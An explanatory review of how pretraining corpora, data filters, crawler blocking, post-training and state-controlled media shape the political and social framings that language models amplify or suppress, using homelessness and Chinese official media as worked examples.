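# How training data and deployment incentives shape the social framings that language models amplify or suppress

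## What a framing is and how a chat model is made

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on them, and people ask these chatbots about elections, wars and the lives of other social groups. A few paragraphs cannot cover everything that is true about such a subject, so an answer emphasizes some causes and people and leaves others out. Communication researchers call this framing. How often a model produces a given framing depends on the text it learned from, the further training that turns it into an assistant, and what companies and governments decide about the finished product.

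### Framing, stance, tone and error

The usual starting point is *Framing* (1993), an essay by the communication scholar Robert Entman. He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text. Information is salient when an audience readily notices and remembers it, and a writer can make it more salient by repeating it, placing it prominently or tying it to familiar symbols. Writers who frame an issue typically define a problem, name its cause, judge those responsible and recommend a remedy, though a text may do only some of this. Entman considered omission as important as emphasis because most readers do not supply an explanation that the text leaves out.

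His best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one program would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. The share was 22 percent when the same program was described, equally accurately, as one under which 400 people would die.

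Homelessness in North America makes a good example for language models, because several accurate descriptions of it compete:

- Housing costs explain far more of the difference in homelessness between places than drug use, mental health, weather or poverty do, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts.
- About two thirds of homeless adults have some form of mental illness, by a cross-country analysis that EconoFact cites.
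- Drug and alcohol problems, which many people regard as individual conduct, are very common among homeless people. *Characteristics of Adults With Addictions and Mental Health Problems* covers 662,614 Albertans with such conditions. Of those who had been homeless in the previous year, 82 percent had a substance use disorder, against 12 percent of the whole group.

These statements are consistent with one another. Rents mostly affect how many people in a city lose their homes, while illness and addiction affect which people do. The Alberta data can even be used to support opposite accounts, because only about one in 200 people in the study had been homeless that year, so nearly everyone with an addiction or a mental illness had somewhere to live. The 82 percent figure also leaves open whether to describe addiction as something people do or as an illness they have.

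The choice of framing matters because the cause people emphasise tends to shape the remedy they propose. CSH's *Call to Action for Addressing Homelessness* (2025), a housing advocacy group's talking points, emphasises rent and argues against forced treatment. The Cicero Institute's *Reducing Homelessness by Confronting Mental Illness and Substance Abuse* (2026) emphasises untreated illness and public safety, and criticises "Housing First", the policy of giving people a home before asking them to accept treatment. Even a single official count can be framed in different ways. The US housing department counted 745,652 homeless people on one night in January 2025. Its press release, which Contra Costa News printed as *HUD Releases 2025 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report to Congress* (2026), led with a 27 percent rise since 2013 and blamed Housing First. The National Alliance to End Homelessness,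 in *Long-Awaited Federal Data Shows the First Overall Reduction in Homelessness Since 2016* (2026), presented the same number as the first decrease in nearly a decade.

A framing is the choice of which aspects, causes, groups and words a text emphasizes when it describes an issue, and which it leaves out. A stance is the side a text takes on a stated question: for, against or neutral. Two writers can take the same stance but frame the issue differently. For example, both may oppose clearing homeless encampments, one because rents leave people nowhere else to go and the other because police sweeps interrupt psychiatric care.

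In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured stance and framing separately. They had eleven open models write news headlines on 14 divisive topics, and estimated each model's stance by comparing its headlines with ones it wrote when told to take a side. Models that agreed on a topic still stressed different details. The models are now old and headlines are very short, so the separation of stance from framing is probably more useful than the particular scores.

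Framing and stance affect each other. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports an experiment with questions that contained politically contested terms or premises that took one side for granted. In all seven models of the main analysis, the premises moved the stance of the answers towards the side they implied. Some of the multiple-choice items used separately written statements, which may differ in more than their framing, so the free-text answers are better evidence of the effect of framing.

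Tone is how warm or hostile the wording is. A tender paragraph about a man's struggle with drink and a contemptuous one about addicts in the park differ in tone, but both locate the cause of homelessness in the individual. This is why Entman warned researchers against simply adding up positive and negative terms. Tone and framing overlap somewhat, since Bang and colleagues count loaded wording as the "style" half of framing, but researchers can't tell from a low hostility score which causes an answer mentions.

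A factual error is a different kind of fault, and official figures can sometimes expose it. *Many Believe Poverty and Homelessness Are Increasing* (2025), an AP-NORC poll of 1,121 US adults, found that 68 percent thought poverty had risen nationally over the previous 25 years, while Census Bureau estimates show a slight decline. A chatbot that repeated this belief would be wrong. One that explained homelessness by rents alone would say nothing false but would leave out a lot, including the finding in *Sticky Homelessness* (2026) that rising rents predict large increases in homelessness while falling rents barely reduce it.

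### From web page to answer

Most companies don't publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, publishes its data along with its models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training with numbers. Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading commercial systems and its recipe is one of many, but the order of the stages is typical.

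The team first collected text, starting with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software removed spam, adult sites, repetitive pages, pages that were too short or too long, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted these pages into 24 topics, including politics, and scored their quality. The quality classifier was trained on examples of good text that included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. To set the share of each topic, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and chose the mixture predicted to give the best results on a set of test tasks. This greatly raised the share of science and software. The highest-scoring pages could be included up to seven times. Combined with academic papers, code and some smaller sources, the pages made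 up a training text of 5.9 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

None of these steps was a decision about how to describe homelessness. Any of them could still change how often each description occurs.

Next-token training turns this text into a base model, a model that can only continue a text. For a passage of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ, training adjusts the model so as to make this sum as small as possible:

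−Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low probability means a large penalty, so training gradually moves the model's probabilities toward the patterns in its training text. After the words "People become homeless because", the model gives some probability to a continuation about rents, some to one about drugs and some to many others. The base distribution is the set of probabilities over all possible continuations of a prompt. If writers in the training text mostly blame drugs after words like these, the base model will give most of the probability to continuations that do the same.

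Olmo's developers then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, a stage called "midtraining". They label more than half of this material synthetic. The material includes sample instructions with answers, and Reddit threads that an OpenAI model had rewritten as quiz questions. A base model of this kind has therefore been trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text.

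Post-training covers all the later stages and turns the base model into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, the base model learns to imitate example answers. For the conversational version of Olmo 3, the examples came from 2.15 million prompts, about 300,000 of them from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Olmo's developers replaced answers by older OpenAI models with answers by GPT-4.1. So where users in that collection had asked about a social question, Olmo presumably learned to frame it much as GPT-4.1 did.

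Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Olmo's developers used about 260,000 prompts and a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. For many pairs, a large model from the Chinese Qwen family wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one from the same family wrote the rejected one, and nobody compared the two. For other pairs, a GPT model judged the answers. The aim was to improve general quality, but if the large Qwen model tends to mention rents and the tiny one tends to mention drugs, DPO will pass on that difference too. Other developers train a separate reward model on such comparisons to score answers. A formula that weighs the score against distance from the starting model then determines how far a framing can move.

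In a last round of reinforcement learning, the model tried out answers in chat, mathematics and code, and automatic scoring rewarded the better ones. The team picked the final version based on its average test score, the length of its answers and what they call a "vibe test".

A few developers also publish snapshots of their models from intermediate stages of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models, from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families, that have snapshots from after each stage of post-training. A researcher can put the same question to every snapshot and see where the answer changes, which isn't possible in an audit of a deployed chatbot because only the finished model is available.

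In that product, the company changes the text given to the model before it answers, without changing the trained model itself. A system prompt, which users usually do not see, carries the company's instructions. A search tool fetches web pages, and a memory feature supplies notes from the user's earlier conversations. All of this reaches the model as text alongside the user's message. In Olmo 3, the system prompt lists the available tools, and their results come back as text in a separate slot. The same chat model can therefore give quite different accounts of homelessness without being retrained. An instruction to cover several viewpoints might lead it to mention all three causes, and a search that returned the housing department's press release might lead it to mention the failure of Housing First.

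### Four yardsticks

A model amplifies a framing if the framing is more common in its answers than in some baseline, and suppresses it if the framing is less common. Public arguments about chatbots often don't name the baseline. There are at least four candidates, which can differ from one another: the training text, the base model, public opinion and the facts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chat model names mental illness as a main cause in 45 percent of its answers about homelessness. The model amplifies that framing relative to a baseline with a lower share and suppresses it relative to one with a higher share.

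| Yardstick | What the researcher counts | Yardstick | Chat model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Documents on homelessness that name mental illness as a main cause | 30% | 45% | Amplified |
| Base model | Continuations of the same question that do so | 55% | 45% | Suppressed |
| Public opinion | Adults who do so in a poll | 70% | 45% | Suppressed |
| Facts | Evidence that mental illness is a main cause | Strong for who becomes homeless, weak for where rates are high | 45% | Depends on the question |

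Two critics could therefore accuse the same model of opposite faults, both using accurate numbers, if one compared it with its training text and the other with polls.

Comparing a chat model with its base model isolates the effect of post-training, which makes this comparison the natural choice for studying causes. A comparison with the training text covers every step from corpus to answer, but few outsiders can make it because they cannot see the text.

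Comparing a chatbot's answers with public opinion shows whether it talks about an issue as its users do, although the public is usually divided. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of adults called substance abuse a major factor in homelessness, 75 percent mental health, 64 percent a lack of affordable housing and 63 percent personal choices. Personal choices were cited by 77 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, and a lack of affordable housing by 54 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. The pollsters also offered a list of causes and let people mark as many as they liked, whereas a chatbot has to come up with causes unprompted. The percentage of its answers that name a given cause will tend to be lower for that reason alone.

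Facts can show that an answer is wrong or that it leaves out a well-supported cause, but they don't determine how often answers should mention each cause. No study of rents or psychiatric diagnoses implies that 45 percent of answers should mention mental illness. This is partly why *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the phrase "political bias", since bias is a deviation from something and political neutrality has no agreed definition. In their work on framing, Bang and colleagues similarly had no reference for what a headline should mention, so they compared the models with one another.

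### Why the base model is not a neutral starting point

The way a base model is made gives little reason to treat the base distribution as how society talks and post-training as interference with it.

Published text is an uneven record of what people think and do. Entman called the frame in a news story "the imprint of power" because politicians and other interests compete to set it. News also favours unusual events. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) quotes a news sentence on homelessness that connects substance use and untreated mental illness with "very public tragedies". The news would probably not cover a family that moves in with relatives after a rent increase.

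Filtering then makes the training text differ even more from the web, because it removes copies of some documents and repeats others. In Olmo's case, exact copies made up 67 percent of the pool when the team removed them. An agency report that hundreds of local papers had reprinted would shrink to one or a few documents, however many people had read it, while a page that the quality grader scored highly could be counted seven times. Both choices have good technical reasons, but neither is based on how widely people hold a view.

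The base distribution is also defined only for a given prompt. The same model will continue "Housing advocates say that homelessness" and "Police say that homelessness" differently, and it will continue a plain question with whatever usually follows such questions online. This is how the invented base model above could name mental illness in 55 percent of its continuations when only 30 percent of the documents do. A researcher who uses the base model as the baseline has to choose the prompts, and a different choice may change the sign of the result.

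Olmo's base model was trained on sample instructions and answers during midtraining, before post-training began, so it may already have shifted partway towards an assistant's way of framing things. If so, a comparison between the base and chat versions would miss that part of the shift.

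## What the training text contains and what filtering changes

A few developers publish their data, so researchers can look for slant in the training text instead of inferring it from a base model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the data behind three families of open models. It covers Olmo 3's main corpus, midtraining material, fine-tuning examples and preference pairs. It also covers Falcon 2's RefinedWeb, a filtered selection from Common Crawl, and the Pile, a mixed collection used to train Pythia, an older research model.

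### Left and right in the documents

The corpora are too large to classify in full, so the team drew uniform random samples, of about 200,000 documents for RefinedWeb and the Pile. They used reservoir sampling, which goes through the corpus once and keeps a fixed number of documents, replacing some along the way so that every document is equally likely to be chosen.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions mentioned partisan vocabulary ("death tax" versus "estate tax"), agreement with party positions, and which aspects of an issue the document emphasized or omitted, so the label mixes stance with framing. If only one model found a lean, the document counted as political. If they found opposite leans, the document got Gemma's label. All other documents counted as neutral, including the great majority,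 which have nothing to do with politics.

On average, about 5.4 percent of the documents in the pre-training corpora had a political lean, compared with about 2.5 percent in Olmo's fine-tuning and preference data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55 in the pre-training corpora, about 6.3 in the fine-tuning data, and about 4.5 in the preference data.

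The labels seem good enough to establish the direction of this imbalance, but not as good for estimating its size. The team tested the models on 2,923 articles from popular US news sites that human experts had labelled, and each model agreed with the experts about 70 percent of the time. Both found only half of the left-leaning articles, against roughly 70 percent of the right-leaning ones, and often labelled the ones they missed neutral. The corpora may therefore lean further left than the counts suggest. False alarms are probably a bigger problem, because each model gave about one neutral article in ten a political label. At that rate, false alarms alone would exceed the 5.4 percent of documents that were labelled political. The models must therefore raise fewer false alarms on ordinary web pages than on political news, but a test on news articles can't show how many fewer.

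Ceron and colleagues also counted documents by publisher, a check that depends less on the classifier. They labelled 94 US news outlets as left- or right-leaning based on the human labels on their articles, then matched web addresses in the corpora to those outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86 percent of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 85 percent in Olmo's main corpus and 80 percent in its midtraining material. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79 percent) lean left, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would have nearly as high a left-leaning share. The count also included only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right, so the check still depends partly on the classifier.

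Left-leaning and right-leaning documents share some subjects, such as the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Left-leaning documents also cover the rights of racial and sexual minorities, gender equality, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones cover taxes and markets, Christianity, guns and policing, net neutrality and abortion law. The mix of left-leaning and right-leaning documents therefore probably varies by subject, which the overall ratio does not show. This could affect an answer about homelessness, since people who write about affordable housing will tend to name rents as the cause.

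Left- and right-leaning documents frame the same subjects differently. In the first version of their paper, which covered the older Olmo 2, Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5 summarize what each side wrote on a topic. On climate, the right-leaning documents stressed economic stability, national sovereignty and doubts about rapid regulation, while the left-leaning ones stressed urgency, scientific authority and fairness. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar split by counting which words appear in the same sentence in FineWeb, another cleaned version of Common Crawl. Compared with websites that both Democrats and Republicans share, those shared mostly by Democrats more often paired "transgender" with "people", "LGBTQ" and "rights", while those shared mostly by Republicans more often paired it with "children", "women"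 and "school". Both groups of sites more often paired "immigrant" with "border", but one also favored "detention" and the other "illegal".

### Scoring a corpus on eight policies

A left or right label doesn't show what a document argues for. Ceron and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether the political documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. The stance score of a corpus on a policy is

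(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. A score of 1 means that every document taking a side supports the policy, −1 that every one opposes it, and 0 an even split. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The score is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 622 / 1,056, or 0.59. The same calculation for all eight policies gives:

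| Policy | Supporting | Opposing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
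| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The score doesn't measure how often a subject comes up. Five times as many documents take a side on civil rights as on migration, so a model trained on them has far more material on civil rights. The score also doesn't capture framing in the strict sense. A document that supports climate policy because it creates jobs and one that supports it because of flood victims each add one to S.

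Two people labelled 200 documents for each policy to test the stance labels. Qwen3.6, one of the two models tested, had an average precision of 0.77 (roughly, the share of its labels that were right) and an average recall of 0.88 (the share of true cases it found). These figures are based on fairly few examples, because only 26 to 68 of the 200 documents for each policy took a side.

### Do models repeat their training text?

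Ceron and colleagues then asked the models about the same eight policies. Most supported the first four policies in the table and opposed free markets, budget cuts and limits on migration. Pythia was the exception on migration, slightly favouring restriction. The researchers also computed the Pearson correlation between each model's eight scores and those of its training text. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of model and dataset. It was 0.92 for Olmo's base model and its main corpus, 0.96 for the fine-tuned Olmo and its fine-tuning data, 0.88 for Falcon and 0.66 for Pythia.

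These numbers are high, but each is based on eight data points. The 95 percent confidence interval for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the one for Pythia includes zero, partly because Pythia often failed to give a valid answer. Base models in general answer policy questions inconsistently.

Suppose a respondent takes the left-wing side on all eight policies in the table above with equal strength, scoring +1 on the first four rows and −1 on the last four. These answers correlate with the RefinedWeb scores at 0.91, slightly better than Falcon's do, although the respondent has never seen RefinedWeb. A high correlation over these eight policies therefore shows mainly that the text and the model lean to the same side. It is much weaker evidence that a model has learned how strongly its corpus leans on each policy.

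The corpora are so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model whose scores match its own training text would match the others about as well. Ceron and colleagues say their design is correlational and cannot show that changing the text would change the model.

Using language models as labellers could also bias the labels. Qwen and Gemma presumably learned from much the same web as the models under study and then went through post-training of their own. If they share a lean with those models, they may mistake some left-leaning text for neutral, which would fit their poor results on left-leaning news. The human labels reduce this problem but don't remove it.

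An independent test used more questions and found a weaker link. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) studied 32 US Supreme Court cases, including one on whether states may ban religious gatherings during a pandemic. A survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 people for their views on each case. The team searched five open corpora for documents on the cases, had Llama 3 rate how far each document supported the ruling, and compared the ratings with the answers of eight chat models. The answers of two versions of the first Olmo model correlated with their own training corpus at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with public opinion. A correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40 percent of the variation between cases, while 0.88 would account for 77 percent.

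Xu and colleagues also had difficulty telling corpora apart. Six of their eight models correlated with three of the corpora, whether or not the models had been trained on them. For the larger Llama 3 model, the correlation with a stand-in for its training text (0.53) was not significantly different from its correlation with the views of Democrats (0.48). They also found no significant link to post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found the closest match with fine-tuning data. It therefore remains unclear whether a chat model's slant comes from pretraining or from later training.

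*C4* (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is an older web corpus that Google used for several models. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines 15 political topics in it and finds a clear progressive lean on social and cultural subjects such as abortion and gender equality. The text was fairly balanced on economic topics, whereas every corpus in Ceron and colleagues' study leaned against free-market policies overall. The two studies used different topics and labelling methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The C4 study also fine-tuned models and reports evidence that slant in web text can pass into the models' answers. Together with the correlations, this makes it likely that web text is one source of the slant in models, but how much it contributes remains unclear.

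### Which publishers let crawlers in

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English, followed by Japanese and Spanish at about 6 percent each, although their source undercounts China. The text developers can collect also increasingly depends on which publishers agree to take part.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier studies found that the large AI companies' crawlers generally follow the file. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would do so, and many publishers then blocked it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by September 2025, 58 percent of politically neutral news outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones.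 They also found that 55 percent of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked it, compared with under 4 percent of those rated low.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, report much the same contrast. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60 percent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023. Both teams took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the two studies don't independently confirm which outlets are neutral or reputable. Robots.txt files also don't show all blocking. Some sites refuse to serve pages to AI crawlers, including some of the misinformation sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied.

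The effect of blocking on training text is harder to establish. In FineWeb, the share of text from websites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 percent in 2020 to 31 percent in 2025, presumably counting only websites with a known audience. The share from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report different figures for the partisan rise depending on the measure, and they don't claim that blocking caused it. They also looked for a decline in the text's educational quality and found a slight improvement.

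Developers can keep text they collected before a site blocked their crawlers, which reduces the effect of blocking. Over a fifth of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational, came from sites that now block Common Crawl's crawler. Some publishers also reduce the effect by selling access. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the *Washington Post*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others. Two companies crawling the web in the same month may therefore collect text from different newspapers, depending on which contracts they have signed.

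### What filters remove

Developers then filter the crawled pages, usually for language, quality and toxicity. A language filter estimates the probability that a page is in English and drops the page if that probability is too low, which can remove text in dialects that were rare in the classifier's training data. A quality filter scores how closely a page resembles text that the developers consider good. A toxicity filter looks for words on a list or applies a classifier trained on examples of abuse.

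Early filters were crude. C4's developers dropped any page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms, regardless of context, which removed pages on sex education and gay life along with pornography. Quality filters of the same period often used Wikipedia as the model of good writing. One method trained a small language model on Wikipedia and discarded pages whose text the model predicted poorly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of these methods, which found that filters built on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users favoured writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, and pushed out minority dialects and languages with little text online.

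Newer filters often rely instead on a language model's ratings or, like Olmo 3's, on examples that include chatbot conversations. The best evidence on dialect suggests that this hasn't helped. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in 12 open corpora. They also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in this variety and on pages in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to keep the pages in white-associated English. Oddly, two of the other three use Wikipedia as a reference, so the choice of reference text can't be the whole explanation.

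Two of their counts come close to an experiment, because they compare the same pool of text with and without one filter:

- C4's word list removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those in African American Language.
- The dialect made up about 0.03 percent of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop.

The counts are rough. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the classifier picked out. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

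Text that survives filtering can also misrepresent the people it seems to come from. Of the filtered C4 texts that contained features of the dialect, the annotators judged that 51 percent were probably not by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating Black speech to sell things. About 12 percent of the documents that the classifier had picked out from filtered C4 shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues also found that C4's word list had removed many texts that their annotators considered stereotyped, as its designers would have wanted. The annotators hardly agreed with one another about stereotypes, however. A developer who dropped the list would get back more of the dialect but also more caricatures of it. Transcripts of everyday conversation would be a better source, and most of the filters were more likely to keep them than lyrics, but few such transcripts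 are online.

The evidence on gender and origin is more mixed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) compared four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. C4's word list flagged 77 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61 percent of the sentences that mentioned women and 47 percent of those that mentioned men. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not the share of all such mentions that a developer would lose. Results also varied by filter. The word list flagged 99 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, while the toxicity classifier behind an earlier Olmo corpus flagged 8 percent of the same sentences. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

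Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues picked many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the figure for ordinary text could well be lower.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that a slur list and several classifiers each removed less than 1 percent of sentences, and that women were the most affected group. Quality filters left most of the toxic text in place. Losses that are small for the corpus as a whole can still be large for a group that has little text in it.

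### Why the political direction survives

Filtering does little to change the politics of a corpus. The four pre-training corpora in Ceron and colleagues' study came from quite different pipelines, yet they lean the same way on all eight policies. On two of these, open foreign policy and free markets, the strength of the leaning in The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated corpora, differs from that in both of Olmo's corpora. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation preserves the direction of a stance but changes its strength on some issues.

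The two sets of findings are compatible. Most filters respond to vocabulary, format and polish, so a well-edited column from the left passes as easily as one from the right. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, none of the four filters flagged a sentence accusing Democrats of letting in foreigners to gain voters. A filter could also remove every document in African American Language and barely change a stance score, because those documents make up around a tenth of a percent of a corpus or less, while documents with a political lean make up about 5 percent.

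That is also why a stable stance score is weak evidence that framings have survived filtering. A corpus could keep its score of 0.59 on environmental protection while losing most of the pages on which farmers or refinery workers describe how a new rule affected them. The remaining arguments would come from journalists and campaigners, in the same proportion for and against. A model trained on that text would take the same side as before but have fewer ways of describing who is affected.

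The claim about direction needs a better test. All four corpora are filtered, and they differ in their sources as well as their filters, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of filtering. A better test would be to run one pool of pages through several filters, count the stances and framings that remain, and train a model on each version.

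## State-controlled media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that state control of the media, which influences the text on the web, already makes commercial chatbots more favorable to some governments, even when the developers are American and take no orders from those governments. The first five of their six studies, which include a training experiment, trace China's official news from a training corpus to the answers of ChatGPT and Claude. The sixth compares 37 other countries.

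### Official text in a Chinese corpus

The team started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to Chinese government scripts and that ran in both commercial and party newspapers. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political doctrine. The team then looked for the same wording in the about 189 million documents that make up the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl.

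A document counted as a match if its cosine similarity with an official article, computed over five-word sequences, was at least 0.2. Two articles that each contain 500 distinct sequences reach this threshold if they share 100. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs in 86 percent of the pairs that one text had copied the other or that both had copied a common source. The other assistant saw such signs in 95 percent.

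About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the training text, matched official wording. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent depending on the keyword, while the share for documents about soccer or the weather was close to the overall rate. Matching documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this ratio exaggerates the contrast because it counts every page that shares official wording and only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

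Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. Most matched pages share only some passages with an official article, and Waight and colleagues think this is mainly because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who left out every known government and news site would therefore still collect most of these documents.

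### Phrases that commercial models remember

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the team tested whether the companies' models could complete official phrases from memory. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish official media from the rest of the corpus, and 1,000 that are typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorized if less than 40 percent of the characters in the model's continuation had to change to match the real ending. The five models had memorized between 3 and almost 10 percent of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. A stricter limit of 20 percent roughly halved the rate.

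To check whether slogans are simply easy to guess, the team counted how the same ten words continue elsewhere in CulturaX. The official phrases were harder to guess, since only about 6 percent of their openings had a single ending in the sample, compared with about 44 percent of ordinary openings. A bigger limitation is that a model can learn a slogan from ordinary sites that repeat it, without having seen an official article. The team therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of those too.

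Since the paper, the team has tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer and larger models memorize more, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the team's companion website. However, the team told only the newer models to continue the text without comment, so part of the increase may come from this change in method.

### One model, three sets of documents

Memorized phrases don't show that official text changes how a model describes China. To test that, the team took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its next-token training on Chinese documents. They did this three times, starting from the same model:

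- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that followed a government script.
- **Unscripted news:** other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- **General web text:** a random sample from CulturaX, without pages that resembled official media, matched by length.

Each run used 64,000 examples, and the team saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then fine-tuned every copy, and the original model, on the same 6,706 mostly English instructions so that all of them could answer questions. They asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China. For each question, GPT-4o compared a copy's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favorable to China. If the extra training had no effect,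 GPT-4o would pick the copy's answer about half the time.

After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the copy won almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted news and general web text also raised the win rate, but by less. The models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after all 64,000 examples give an idea of what a win can look like:

| Added training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. The central government concentrates power in its hands. |
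| General web text | Yes. The Communist Party leads a unitary system. |
| Unscripted news | No. China is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system. |
| Scripted news | No. China is a democracy, and its socialist system reflects "people's democracy". |

The framing changes along with the stance. The original model describes the system by who holds power, while the model trained on scripted news describes it by whom it is supposed to represent. Other answers fit this pattern less clearly. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the original model already answered that they were to some extent. The model trained on general web text called them fair and added, wrongly, that China has a multi-party system. The model trained on unscripted news gave the most critical answer of the four. The average over 144 questions is much better evidence than any single answer.

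Comparing the three sets shows that adding Chinese text of any kind would not have produced the whole effect, since general web text had a weaker one. The style of Chinese newspapers and their general choice of subjects don't fully explain it either, because the unscripted articles came from the same kind of newspaper, in the same years and on the same broad topics.

The scripted and unscripted articles may still differ in the events they cover. The team matched them on categories as wide as "business and finance" or "local politics", and some differences in topic remain according to the supplement, although the paper describes the unscripted articles as covering "similar events". Scripted articles may report more party meetings, for instance. Because the unscripted articles also come from state-controlled newspapers, the gap between the two sets measures the effect of scripting, and the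 effect of media control as a whole is probably larger.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to commercial models. The last text in training tends to influence a model most, and here the official text came near the end. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could dilute its effect. The team got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. However, the effect shrank when they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, so post-training in Chinese may undo part of it. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and do not estimate the size of the effect in ChatGPT.

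### Why repetition and language matter

If many newspapers print the same script and other sites borrow its phrases, the same words repeatedly follow the same names in the training text, and the model learns to give those words a high probability. Removing duplicate pages doesn't solve this. CulturaX still contained 3.1 million matches after deduplication, presumably because most of these pages are not complete copies.

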